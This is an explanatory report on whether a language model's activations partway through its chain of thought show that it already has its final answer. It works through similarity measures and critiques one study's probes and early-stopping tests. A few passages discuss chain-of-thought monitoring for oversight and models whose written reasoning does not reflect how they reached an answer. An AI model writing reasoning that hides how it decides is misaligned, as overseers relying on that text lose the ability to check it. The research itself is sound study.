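# Similarity of a Model's Activations Across Reasoning Steps as Evidence That It Already Has Its Answer

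## The question and the background it needs

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. As a model writes, it computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers that researchers can record at every word. Some researchers have compared the activations partway through the reasoning with those at the end and found them very similar. They suggested that the model may have had its answer early, in which case the rest of the reasoning added little. But two sets of activations can be similar for many reasons besides a shared answer.

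### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass. Each layer changes the vector, partly through attention, which mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

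A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Users first got such chains by asking for them, typically by ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS write them without being asked, because their developers trained them with reinforcement learning. In this setting, that mostly means rewarding the model for ending on a correct answer. How well the chain reflects the computation behind the answer is an open question, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled". A prefix is the question plus the part of the chain written up to a given point.

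### What an early hidden state can hold

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) formalize this by writing the model's output at position i as a function of tokens 1 to i only. The hidden states that produce the output are limited in the same way, so an early state cannot contain later text. If someone cuts a chain of thought after its fiftieth token, the hidden states of the first fifty tokens do not change.

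A language model's hidden state can also carry information about later text. *Future Lens* (2023) describes simple linear models that try to predict, from a single hidden state, what the language model will output several tokens later. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why such prediction works. The model might compute features that are useless for the next token but useful later, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help with the next token might also help with later ones, so that the model leaves "breadcrumbs" without any preparation.

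To tell these apart, they trained models while blocking any learning signal from later tokens to earlier positions, then measured how much worse the models performed. Performance fell sharply on an artificial task that rewards advance preparation. It fell only slightly for small language models such as GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs, but preparation began to matter in larger ones such as Pythia 2.8B. The task also matters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the link between early computation and later states faded quickly on a grammar task but persisted or even grew on a path-finding task.

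An answer can also be "already there" in a misleading sense, because the text so far determines it. Experimenters often run a model deterministically, so that it always takes the most probable next token. The question alone, or any longer prefix, then fixes all the text that follows, including the final answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that continuing such a run from its midpoint just reproduces the same ending, so a constant ending is no evidence of early commitment. The result of a long division is also fixed before anyone has done it. The claim that a model already has its answer is interesting only if the early hidden states hold that answer in a form the model can use without still having to work it out.

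### The inference, and what hangs on it

This report examines the inference that if a model's hidden states partway through a chain of thought resemble those at the end, the model already has its answer at that point. People often infer further that the model could stop there without losing anything. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) state the first inference cautiously, writing that early states "may" encode both the final answer and the chance of getting it right.

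Whether this inference is sound matters for both computing time and oversight. Every token of reasoning takes computing time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning models once a classifier reading their activations was confident of the answer. At similar accuracy, this saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For oversight, developers hope to catch bad intentions or faulty logic by reading the chain, which is less likely to work if the model settled its answer before writing most of it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures it describes as imperfect, that chains will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, partly because models are getting better at reasoning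 without writing.

### One problem, three routes to the same reply

A problem from the study by Afzal and colleagues shows how little an early answer settles. A high school has 900 students: 300 freshmen, 200 sophomores and 400 juniors. The task is to find how many students from each grade belong in a stratified sample of 45, meaning one that keeps each grade's share. The four options list freshmen, sophomores and juniors in that order: A is 15, 5 and 25; B is 15, 15 and 15; C is 10, 5 and 30; and D is 15, 10 and 20.

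The model, Llama-3.1-8B, began by writing that it needed each grade's proportion and would then apply it to the sample. The experimenters cut it off at 30% of its full response, in the middle of the word "grade", before it had worked out a single number. They told it to stop computing and to give the answer if it already knew it. It replied "15, 10, 20", which is D and is correct. (The case is a flattering one. Across 100 problems from Chinese school exams, the reply at 30% matched the model's final answer only 37 times.)

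Perhaps the model had already arrived at 15, 10 and 20 in the hidden states of the question or of those first lines, and the instruction only prompted it to state them. The inference depends on this explanation.

The model could also have computed the answer when asked. A sample of 45 from 900 is one student in 20, so the model only has to divide each grade by 20: 300 gives 15, 200 gives 10, and 400 gives 20. It could do this after the interruption, even when instructed to stop computing, because each token of the instruction goes through every layer. The model then writes its three numbers in order, so the second can build on the first. Boppana and colleagues note that their own version of the test also gives the model a few extra forward passes before it answers.

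The model could also have picked the answer from the list. All four options add up to 45, so the total doesn't help in choosing. But the school has twice as many juniors as sophomores (400 and 200), and D is the only option with that ratio, so the model could choose it without using the sample size. A blind guess would also be right one time in four.

The reply is the same in all three cases. A high similarity score between the state at the cut and the state at the end would also fit all three, because both states come from the same problem, with the same grades and options in the context.

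### Five claims that run together

Discussions of this evidence tend to slide between five statements. For the student problem they come out as follows.

1. The states are similar: the hidden state at the cut and the one at the end of the finished chain get a high representation-similarity score.
2. Success is predictable: from the state at the cut, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can tell that the model will get this problem right.
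3. The answer is decodable: a probe can read "D", or the three numbers, from the state at the cut.
4. The model would give that answer if stopped. Testing this means forced answering, which is to cut the chain short and make the model answer at once.
5. The later steps no longer affect the answer.

The fifth is the one that people usually care about, and none of the others entails it.

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while a choice among four options carries two bits of information, so two states could be very similar even if only one of them encodes the answer. Both might represent school mathematics, three grades, numbered steps and English prose, while only the later one indicates that the answer is D. A similarity score computed over whole states might barely reflect that difference, even though it could be exactly what the later steps supply. Two states can also encode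 the same answer but look dissimilar because the model is processing different text.

Predicting that a model will solve a problem doesn't require having the answer. A teacher can expect a good pupil to solve a problem that the teacher hasn't solved. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the first written token, using competition mathematics problems. The probes ranked problems by how hard humans find them with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and by how often the model itself solves them with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. Information about difficulty is enough to produce results like these. Success may also be predictable because the model will reliably carry out the remaining reasoning steps, so predictability doesn't show that those steps are unnecessary.

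A model's answer can also be available early and be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly a small Qwen model favoured "yes" over "no" as it worked towards a verdict on simple sums. In eight runs, its preference settled early on a wrong answer.

Decoding an answer with a probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model will use that information or stick to it. The clearest case comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which gave five small models a task called Anachronisms, where they had to judge whether a statement about a historical event contains something from the wrong period. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the models' final answers with scores of at least 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most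 a fifth of the answers in each model. By both tests, the answer was there at the start. Yet a misleading chain flipped more than half of the answers in every model, so the models followed the text even though they did not need it. Cox and colleagues call whether an answer can be overridden "a separate question" from whether it formed early, which seems right.

Forced answering is the strongest of the four and the easiest to overinterpret. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B answers D when stopped at 30% of its reasoning and D again at the end. In between, it might have switched to A and back. Its probability for D might also have risen from 45% at the cut to 99% at the end, which matters when the model samples its tokens at random rather than always taking the most probable one. Testing after every step can detect both kinds of change. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues,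 2026) does this and finds that the answer's probability often jumps to a stable high value in a single step. It calls the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they leave that probability unchanged. Cutting chains at this point shortened them by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

But even a perfectly stable probability describes only the text the model actually wrote, not what would have happened with a different continuation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, reports both kinds of test on eight multiple-choice tasks. One test truncated the chain, and the other put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The study's score rises as more answers change, and it was higher for the mistake test on all eight tasks, including 0.52 against 0.44 on algebra word problems and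 0.21 against 0.12 on MMLU. The comparison isn't clean, because the model resampled the rest of its chain after the mistake, and resampling alone can change some answers. Still, leaving out the later text is a different intervention from changing it, and these scores fit the Anachronisms result.

The fifth claim has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the steps the model wrote made no difference to its answer. On the strong reading, no steps it could have written would have changed the answer. The weak reading is enough for someone who wants to save tokens, and it hardly matters to them whether Llama-3.1-8B already held "15, 10, 20" when its reasoning was cut off or divided by 20 only when asked for the answer. Finding out whether the written reasoning steers the model requires evidence about the strong reading.

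## How similarity is measured and what a score means

Whether two hidden states count as similar depends on the formula used. Cosine similarity compares two individual states. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), SVCCA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two sets of states, so their scores describe each pair of sets as a whole rather than any particular pair of states.

### Cosine similarity

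For two hidden states x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either state by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, and so does rotating both states in the same way. Adding the same vector to both states does change it, and this can make unrelated states look almost identical.

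A shared offset can make the cosine between two hidden states high even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose every hidden state contains the same offset of length 10, plus its own deviation of length 1. If two states' deviations are at right angles to each other and to the offset, the states' dot product is 10² = 100 and each has a squared length of 10² + 1² = 101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the deviations pointed in opposite directions, as they might for "yes" and "no", the cosine would still be 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting the offset first gives cosines of 0 and −1. In a real model, shared wording or format could produce such an offset.

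Cosine similarity and the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens can both be measured within a single chain of thought. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured this distance at every layer of the reasoning models they studied and found that it tended to be larger in chains that ended in a correct answer.

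### Canonical correlation

To compare sets of hidden states, an experimenter runs the model on n problems and takes one state from each chain, say at 30% of its length. These states form a table X, with one row per problem and one column for each of the p numbers in a state. A second table, Y, holds the final states of the same chains in the same order. The experimenter then centres each column by subtracting its mean, which removes any offset that all the states share.

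*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of comparing neural networks. It treats a neuron as the list of its outputs over a whole dataset, and a layer as the space that those lists span, so the method compares how states vary from problem to problem. A single problem has no variation, so centring turns its row into zeros and the formulas give 0/0. A score of 0.9 between the 30% point and the end therefore describes the dataset and doesn't show whether the model had its answer to the school problem at 30%. The same score could come from a dataset where the model settles some answers early and others late.

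CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the problems:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weight vectors w and v.

It then finds the next best pair, with the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table. This continues until the smaller table runs out of dimensions and yields a list of correlations between 0 and 1, in falling order. There are two usual ways to turn m of them into one score:

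mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²) / m

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists both the mean canonical correlation and the mean squared canonical correlation as standard scores. The two can differ considerably, since a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.16 when squared, so a reported "CCA similarity" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it used.

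CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either table, meaning any reversible remixing of its columns. A reasonable argument for this is that a network's next layer begins by remixing its inputs anyway, so a remixed representation can work just as well once the layer's weights change to match.

When comparing steps in a sequence, though, CCA's invariance to rotation can hide changes between them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) built a recurrent network, which updates a single hidden state step by step, that only rotated its state at each step. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting states and compared every step with the final step. All the steps were alike by CCA, but not by cosine or Euclidean distance. CCA's result is correct in the sense that a rotation loses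 no information. But a language model's weights are fixed while it reasons. If a hidden state must still be rotated before the output layer can turn it into the right answer, the model has more computation to do, yet CCA gives that state the same score as a finished one.

Morcos and colleagues also tested trained recurrent language models on ordinary text, comparing each of 20 successive steps with the final one. Even CCA showed little similarity until late in the sequence. When they instead repeated the same input, starting near the beginning of the text, the steps became highly similar. Similarity between steps thus depended heavily on whether the input was changing.

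### SVCCA

Plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, including directions that are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing a 50-dimensional representation A with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger representations contain all of A, but the other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful information that A lacks in the other. CCA gives the same correlations in both cases, with fifty 1s and 0 for everything else.

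SVCCA tries to remove the noise first:

1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each table. This rewrites the table as a set of uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much of the variance each one explains. Keep the top directions that together explain a chosen share, usually 99%.
3. Run CCA on the two reduced tables.
4. Average the resulting correlations, so that SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k, where k is the number of directions in the smaller reduced table.

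Rotating either table's columns or multiplying the whole table by a constant doesn't change the score. Other invertible transformations leave it unchanged only if the retained directions stay the same.

Researchers choose different cut-offs in step 2. Raghu and colleagues describe theirs as 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values rather than their squares, which generally keeps more directions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten directions.

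Behind the cut-off lies the assumption that directions with more variance matter more. Raghu and colleagues have some evidence for a related point. In an image classifier with a 512-neuron layer, the top 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Morcos and colleagues add that many canonical correlations kept changing during training after a network's performance had levelled off, which suggests that the directions involved were unnecessary. They proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a weighted average of the correlations:

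PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Each hᵢ therefore counts for more if it accounts for more of the original activations.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the relations between problems. For each set of states they compute the dot product between every pair of problems, which gives an n-by-n table of how alike the model's states are for any two of them. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. For the usual linear version, this simplifies to

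CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ now means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Like SVCCA, it ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but stretching a single direction changes it. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), another survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in a way that shows what drives it:

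CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The uᵢ are the uncorrelated directions in X, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is proportional to the variance that uᵢ explains. The vⱼ and μⱼ are defined the same way for Y. Without the λs and μs, the sum would be the same as in mean squared CCA. They weight each match in proportion to the product of two variances, so a few high-variance directions can determine nearly the whole score.

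### Scores that unrelated data can reach

CCA can't measure similarity when there are no more problems than dimensions. Afzal and colleagues, for instance, had hidden states of 4,096 numbers and test sets of 1,000 problems. A weighted sum of 4,096 columns has enough free weights to reproduce almost any list of 1,000 values, so the columns of either table can be combined to match those of the other. If the data are full-rank (no problem's state is an exact weighted sum of the others'), every canonical correlation is then 1, even if one table contains random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any score unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same value for all full-rank data of this shape.

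Reducing the data to k directions lowers the score for unrelated sets, but not to zero. With n problems, each reduced table spans k of the n dimensions in which a list of n values can vary. A random direction in those n dimensions has, on average, a fraction k/n of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional space. Two unrelated sets therefore have a mean squared correlation of about k/n, which is 0.2 for 200 directions and 1,000 problems. Without the reduction, unrelated sets of 4,096-number states would score about 0.41 even over 10,000 problems.

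SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, so its chance score is higher. When the mean squared correlation is 0.2, the mean correlation is between 0.2 and √0.2 (about 0.45), so an SVCCA score of 0.4 might be no better than chance. The chance score can also differ between datasets, because a 99% cut-off keeps more directions when the variance is spread more widely. One dataset could then score higher than another even if its early and late states are no more closely related.

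An experimenter can measure the floor by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each early state is paired with the final state of some other problem, and recomputing the score. Morcos and colleagues describe a formal alternative, Bartlett's test, which estimates how many of the correlations are statistically significant. They didn't pursue it because it requires a lot of computation.

CKA remains usable when there are more dimensions than problems, which is partly why it was introduced. But it also gives unrelated activations a score above zero. For unrelated noise spread evenly over p dimensions, linear CKA is about p/(n + p), where n is the number of problems. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.80 for 1,000 problems and 0.29 for 10,000. The score is lower when a few directions hold most of the variance. An unbiased version of CKA also exists, and the shuffling test works for both versions.

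### High scores without the answer, and low scores with it

A score can mislead even with unlimited problems and no chance floor, as a toy model shows. In the toy model, each hidden state consists of two numbers built from independent features that all have mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is one of these features, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with both equally common. The SVCCA cut-offs below are shares of variance.

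| | Early state | Final state | Early state holds the answer? | CKA | SVCCA, 90% cut-off | SVCCA, 99% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared topic | (3 × topic, noise) | (3 × topic, answer) | No | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared answer | (3 × old context, answer) | (3 × new context, answer) | Yes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the shared-topic case, a probe trained on the early state would do no better than a coin toss. Only the topic has a nonzero covariance between the two sets, 3 × 3 = 9, so the numerator of the CKA formula is 9² = 81 (a factor of n² cancels). Each set has variances of 9 and 1, so each term in the denominator is √(9² + 1²) = √82, and the score is 81/82, or about 0.99. For SVCCA, the topic explains 90% of the variance in each set, so a 90% cut-off keeps only the topic and gives a score of 1. A 99% cut-off keeps both directions, which have correlations of 1 and 0, and gives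 an average of 0.5.

In the shared-answer case, a probe could read the answer perfectly from either state. But the answer has a variance of only 1, and the larger feature has changed completely between the two states. The numerator of the CKA formula is 1² = 1 and the denominator is still 82, so the score is 1/82, or about 0.01. SVCCA with a 90% cut-off discards the answer and compares two unrelated contexts, which gives 0. With a 99% cut-off, it again averages 1 and 0, which gives 0.5.

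High similarity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an early state to hold the answer. SVCCA with the stricter cut-off gives 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't solve the problem.

The result also doesn't depend on the number 3. If the topic is s times as large as the answer, CKA in the shared-topic case is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1), which is 0.94 even when s is only 2. The answer might take up a larger share of a real hidden state, though. The toy model shows only that the scores can be misleading. How misleading they are in practice depends on how much of the variance the answer accounts for.

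### How the measures have done in tests

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten image classifiers that they had trained identically except for the random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 15.1% with SVCCA using the mean squared correlation, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 9.9% with SVCCA using the mean correlation.

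These figures probably understate how well SVCCA would work on a language model. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure did reasonably well. The check also tests only whether a measure can match layers, which it could do without detecting a small piece of information such as an answer.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, are more relevant here because they tested whether similarity scores follow what a probe can read. They took hidden states from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted principal components (the variance-ordered directions that SVCCA also uses), starting with the smallest. As they deleted components, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change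 as detectable once the altered states differed from the originals by more than the states of two BERT models trained from different random starts differ from each other.

With CKA, the change became detectable only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance. So, as in the shared-topic case, a real model's states can lose much of their information about the label while CKA still scores them as essentially the same.

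PWCCA did better on this test but had the opposite weakness. By its scores, the seventh layer of a BERT model differed more from the seventh layer of another BERT model with a different random initialization than from any other layer in its own model. This matters less for reasoning steps, where both states come from the same model.

Ding and colleagues also tested an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible. The last column below gives the rank correlation between each measure's distances and the differences in probe accuracy, across BERT models with different numbers of components deleted.

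| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) | Rank correlation with probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 |

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it did consistently well across most of their tests. Using it still wouldn't justify inferring an answer from similarity, though. In the toy model, the Procrustes distance, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 2, is 0.2 for the shared topic and 1.8 for the shared answer, so it is wrong in the same direction as CKA.

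No similarity measure did well on the hardest tests. Ding and colleagues trained 100 BERT models from different random starts and asked whether models with more similar hidden states also had more similar accuracy on deliberately difficult inputs. For a set of numerical problems, the rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

In one case, similarity to the final layer did indicate that the network had already finished its work. Kornblith and colleagues built an image classifier with eight times the usual depth by repeating its layers. Using CKA, they found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network, so the later layers were adding nothing.

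That case is easier than a chain of thought for two reasons. Every layer was processing the same image, whereas a reasoning model keeps reading new text, and image classes seem to dominate the late layers of such networks. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two ordinary classifiers trained on ten kinds of image, the representations in the second-to-last layer had about ten dimensions in common, one for each class. If the answer accounts for most of the variation, a similarity score largely measures the answer. We can't assume that it does in the hidden states of a model halfway through an algebra problem, and checking requires a probe like the one Kornblith and colleagues trained.

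## Comparing partial reasoning with finished reasoning

Afzal and colleagues ran a probe, a similarity comparison and a stopping test on chains of thought from the same datasets, so their study can be used to check whether the three agree. They asked whether hidden states can be used to predict, before a chain is finished, that it will end in a correct answer. They also asked whether a model has completed its calculation if its later states predict success no better than its early ones, and they used the similarity scores to support the idea that it has.

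### Problems, chains and labels

The study used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three sets of mathematics problems. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra problems, Olympiad has competition problems, and Cn-k12 has Chinese school exercises translated into English. Each model reasoned step by step with deterministic decoding and could write at most 512 tokens. Llama solved 62.3% of the AQuA problems, 28% of Cn-k12 and 22% of Olympiad.

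For each model and dataset, Afzal and colleagues then selected 10,000 problems to train the probe and 1,000 to test it, so that half of the chains were correct. This balance stops a probe from scoring well by always predicting the more common outcome, but a probe could still score well by telling easy problems from hard ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded most of the chains for correctness, but master's students graded Llama's test chains by hand. The students marked between 52.6% and 56.3% of those chains correct, depending on the dataset. Always predicting success for Llama would therefore score slightly above 50%, and 56.3% on AQuA.

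The experimenters cut each reasoning chain after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its tokens, ran the model on the question plus the partial chain, and recorded the hidden state of the last token. The 0% point is the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on BERT features of the text instead of the reasoning model's hidden states.

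### Predicting success from partial chains

The table gives the percentage of test chains whose outcome each classifier predicted correctly.

| Model and dataset | Probe, 0% | Probe, 50% | Probe, 90% | Probe, 100% | BERT, 0% | BERT, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
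| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

With 1,000 test problems, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Llama's results on Olympiad and Cn-k12 are therefore flat, meaning a probe given the state at the end of the chain does no better than one given only the state at the end of the prompt. Afzal and colleagues base their argument on these "two of six cases." On the same two datasets, Mistral's accuracy rose by about four points.

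Afzal and colleagues compared layers by their accuracy on the test set before generation, then reused the best ones for the later cuts. Only the 0% figure is therefore the best of many attempts, which raises it relative to the later figures and flattens the curves a little. The effect is probably small, but it favours the conclusion that later steps add nothing.

On AQuA, most of the improvement comes late. The probe's accuracy for Llama was still 62.9% when the model had written 80% of its chain, and its accuracy for Mistral rose nearly 13 points in the last tenth. By then, the model has usually written down a result and can compare it with the options. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral got an AQuA problem wrong, it often ended by suggesting that the question was faulty. In one case, it calculated 25/189, didn't find that among the options and concluded that they must contain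 a mistake. Even BERT can identify a wrong answer from remarks like this, and its accuracy on these chains also rose. BERT detected nothing comparable in Llama's chains, so any clue there must have been subtler. Still, AQuA may differ from the other datasets because a model can detect its errors by checking the options, and not necessarily because its calculation finishes later.

### The similarity comparison

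Because the curves were flat, Afzal and colleagues suspected that Llama's early and late states contained the same information. A probe's results can be misleading, so they also used SVCCA, which doesn't involve training a classifier. They compared Llama's states at each cut with those at the end of the chain, using layer 14, one of the two layers where the probe had worked best on all three datasets.

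AQuA had the lowest similarity between early and final states. This surprised them because AQuA has the shortest chains (287 tokens on average, against 327 for Cn-k12 and 402 for Olympiad), and one might expect states fewer tokens apart to be more alike. They noted that the two datasets with higher similarity were the two where later steps hadn't helped the probe, and on that basis suggested that the early states may encode the final answer itself. In their abstract, they go further and conclude that reasoning "can often stop early without loss".

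The comparison is hard to assess because Afzal and colleagues plot the scores without listing them and don't report the number of problems or the variance cut-off. Without both figures, readers can't tell how much of each score is due to chance. Afzal and colleagues mention 1,000 samples only for a different use of SVCCA, which compared states with and without the step-by-step prompt.

Even if the scores are sound, the argument relies on a match between two rankings of three datasets, from one layer of one model. AQuA is the outlier in both rankings, which would happen one time in three even if similarity were unrelated to the probe results. The Mistral data could have provided a second test, but the paper includes no similarity scores for that model.

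### Making Llama answer early

Afzal and colleagues tested their inference directly. They interrupted Llama on 100 problems from each dataset and, as in the stratified-sampling example, told it to give the answer in two or three words. Annotators compared this reply with the answer Llama gave when allowed to continue. They checked three cuts per dataset, one at 99% of the chain and two where the probe had done well.

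| Dataset | Cut | Same as final answer | Final answer wrong, early answer right | Early answers correct | Correct with no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 50% | 40 | 15 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA | 70% | 48 | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA | 99% | 81 | 5 | 59 | 38 |
| Olympiad | 30% | 21 | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| Olympiad | 50% | 28 | 2 | 22 | 19 |
| Olympiad | 99% | 57 | 2 | 33 | 19 |
| Cn-k12 | 30% | 37 | 7 | 32 | 24 |
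| Cn-k12 | 50% | 42 | 7 | 33 | 24 |
| Cn-k12 | 99% | 88 | 3 | 47 | 24 |

If high similarity meant that Llama already had its answer, its replies halfway through reasoning should have matched its final answers most often on Olympiad and Cn-k12. They matched on 42 of the Cn-k12 problems but only 28 of the Olympiad ones. Olympiad had the lowest agreement of the three datasets, despite its flat probe curve and higher similarity than AQuA.

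Afzal and colleagues reply that the instruction was at fault, because they hadn't trained Llama to respond to it. They call the results brittle, noting that agreement on Olympiad was only 57% even with 99% of the chain in place. This defence is fair, because the missing 1% of an average Olympiad chain is only about four tokens. Llama should usually have been able to copy its result from the text.

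The 512-token limit may also help explain the 57%, since an early reply had nothing to match if the chain hit the limit before reaching an answer, but it can't account for all of the failures. At 99%, 33 early answers were correct. Two of these replaced a wrong final answer, and the other 31 matched a correct one. If the 100 problems were balanced like the larger sets, Llama had around 50 correct final answers, all from chains that must have reached an answer. The instruction therefore failed on roughly 20 chains that ended correctly. The same calculation for AQuA gives 54 matches, nearly all of the expected correct answers. A request for two or three words suits an option letter better than the answer to a competition problem.

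The ranking of the datasets at the halfway point depends on which corrections are applied. The raw figures put Olympiad last. Dividing each figure by the same dataset's agreement at 99%, as a rough allowance for failures of the instruction, gives 49% for AQuA, 49% for Olympiad and 48% for Cn-k12, which is effectively a tie. AQuA questions also have five answer options, so a blind guess would match the final answer about one time in five. Allowing for that as well would lower AQuA to about a third and put it last, as expected from the similarity scores. With only 100 problems per dataset, each raw figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, which is too wide to settle the ranking, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the paper's inference.

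The loss of accuracy from stopping early is clearer. When stopped halfway through its reasoning, Llama gave 37 correct answers on AQuA, 22 on Olympiad and 33 on Cn-k12, whereas its finished chains should have yielded about 50 on each. A better instruction might narrow this gap, and later studies of early stopping have used other methods. But nothing in this experiment supports stopping "without loss", and the abstract itself states that a gap remains.

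Afzal and colleagues also claim that stopping midway slightly beat answering without any chain on AQuA and Cn-k12, which they describe as the two datasets where later steps hadn't helped the probe. But those two datasets were Olympiad and Cn-k12, as they write elsewhere in the paper. Stopping midway also didn't beat answering without a chain on AQuA, where Llama got 37 problems right when stopped at either 50% or 70%, and 38 with no chain. Only Cn-k12 shows a sizable gain, 33 against 24, and with 100 problems even that could be chance. Both errors remain in the version published in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

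### Difficulty as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the flat curves is that a probe can predict success from difficulty alone. A problem that is hard for Llama at the start is usually still hard for it halfway through, so such a probe could do about equally well at every cut, whether or not Llama had the answer.

The results at 0% favour this explanation. Afzal and colleagues also had Llama answer the problems in the balanced sets without a chain of thought. It solved only 17.69% of Olympiad and 25.55% of Cn-k12, compared with the 50% it solved with one. Of the problems it solved with a chain, it also solved about a quarter without one on Olympiad (12.92% of all problems out of 49.89%) and about 35% on Cn-k12. Yet the probe's accuracy in predicting success on Olympiad was already at its highest, 76.4%, before the first token. For most of the problems Llama went on to solve, the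 probe can't have been detecting an answer that Llama was ready to give. The flat accuracy curve after that point is therefore not evidence that Llama already had its answer.

(The figure for AQuA without a chain is 9.2%, which would make the argument look even stronger, but it's hard to trust. Random guessing among five options would do better, and in the stopping experiment Llama got 38 of 100 AQuA problems right with no chain. The corresponding figures for Olympiad and Cn-k12 agree much more closely.)

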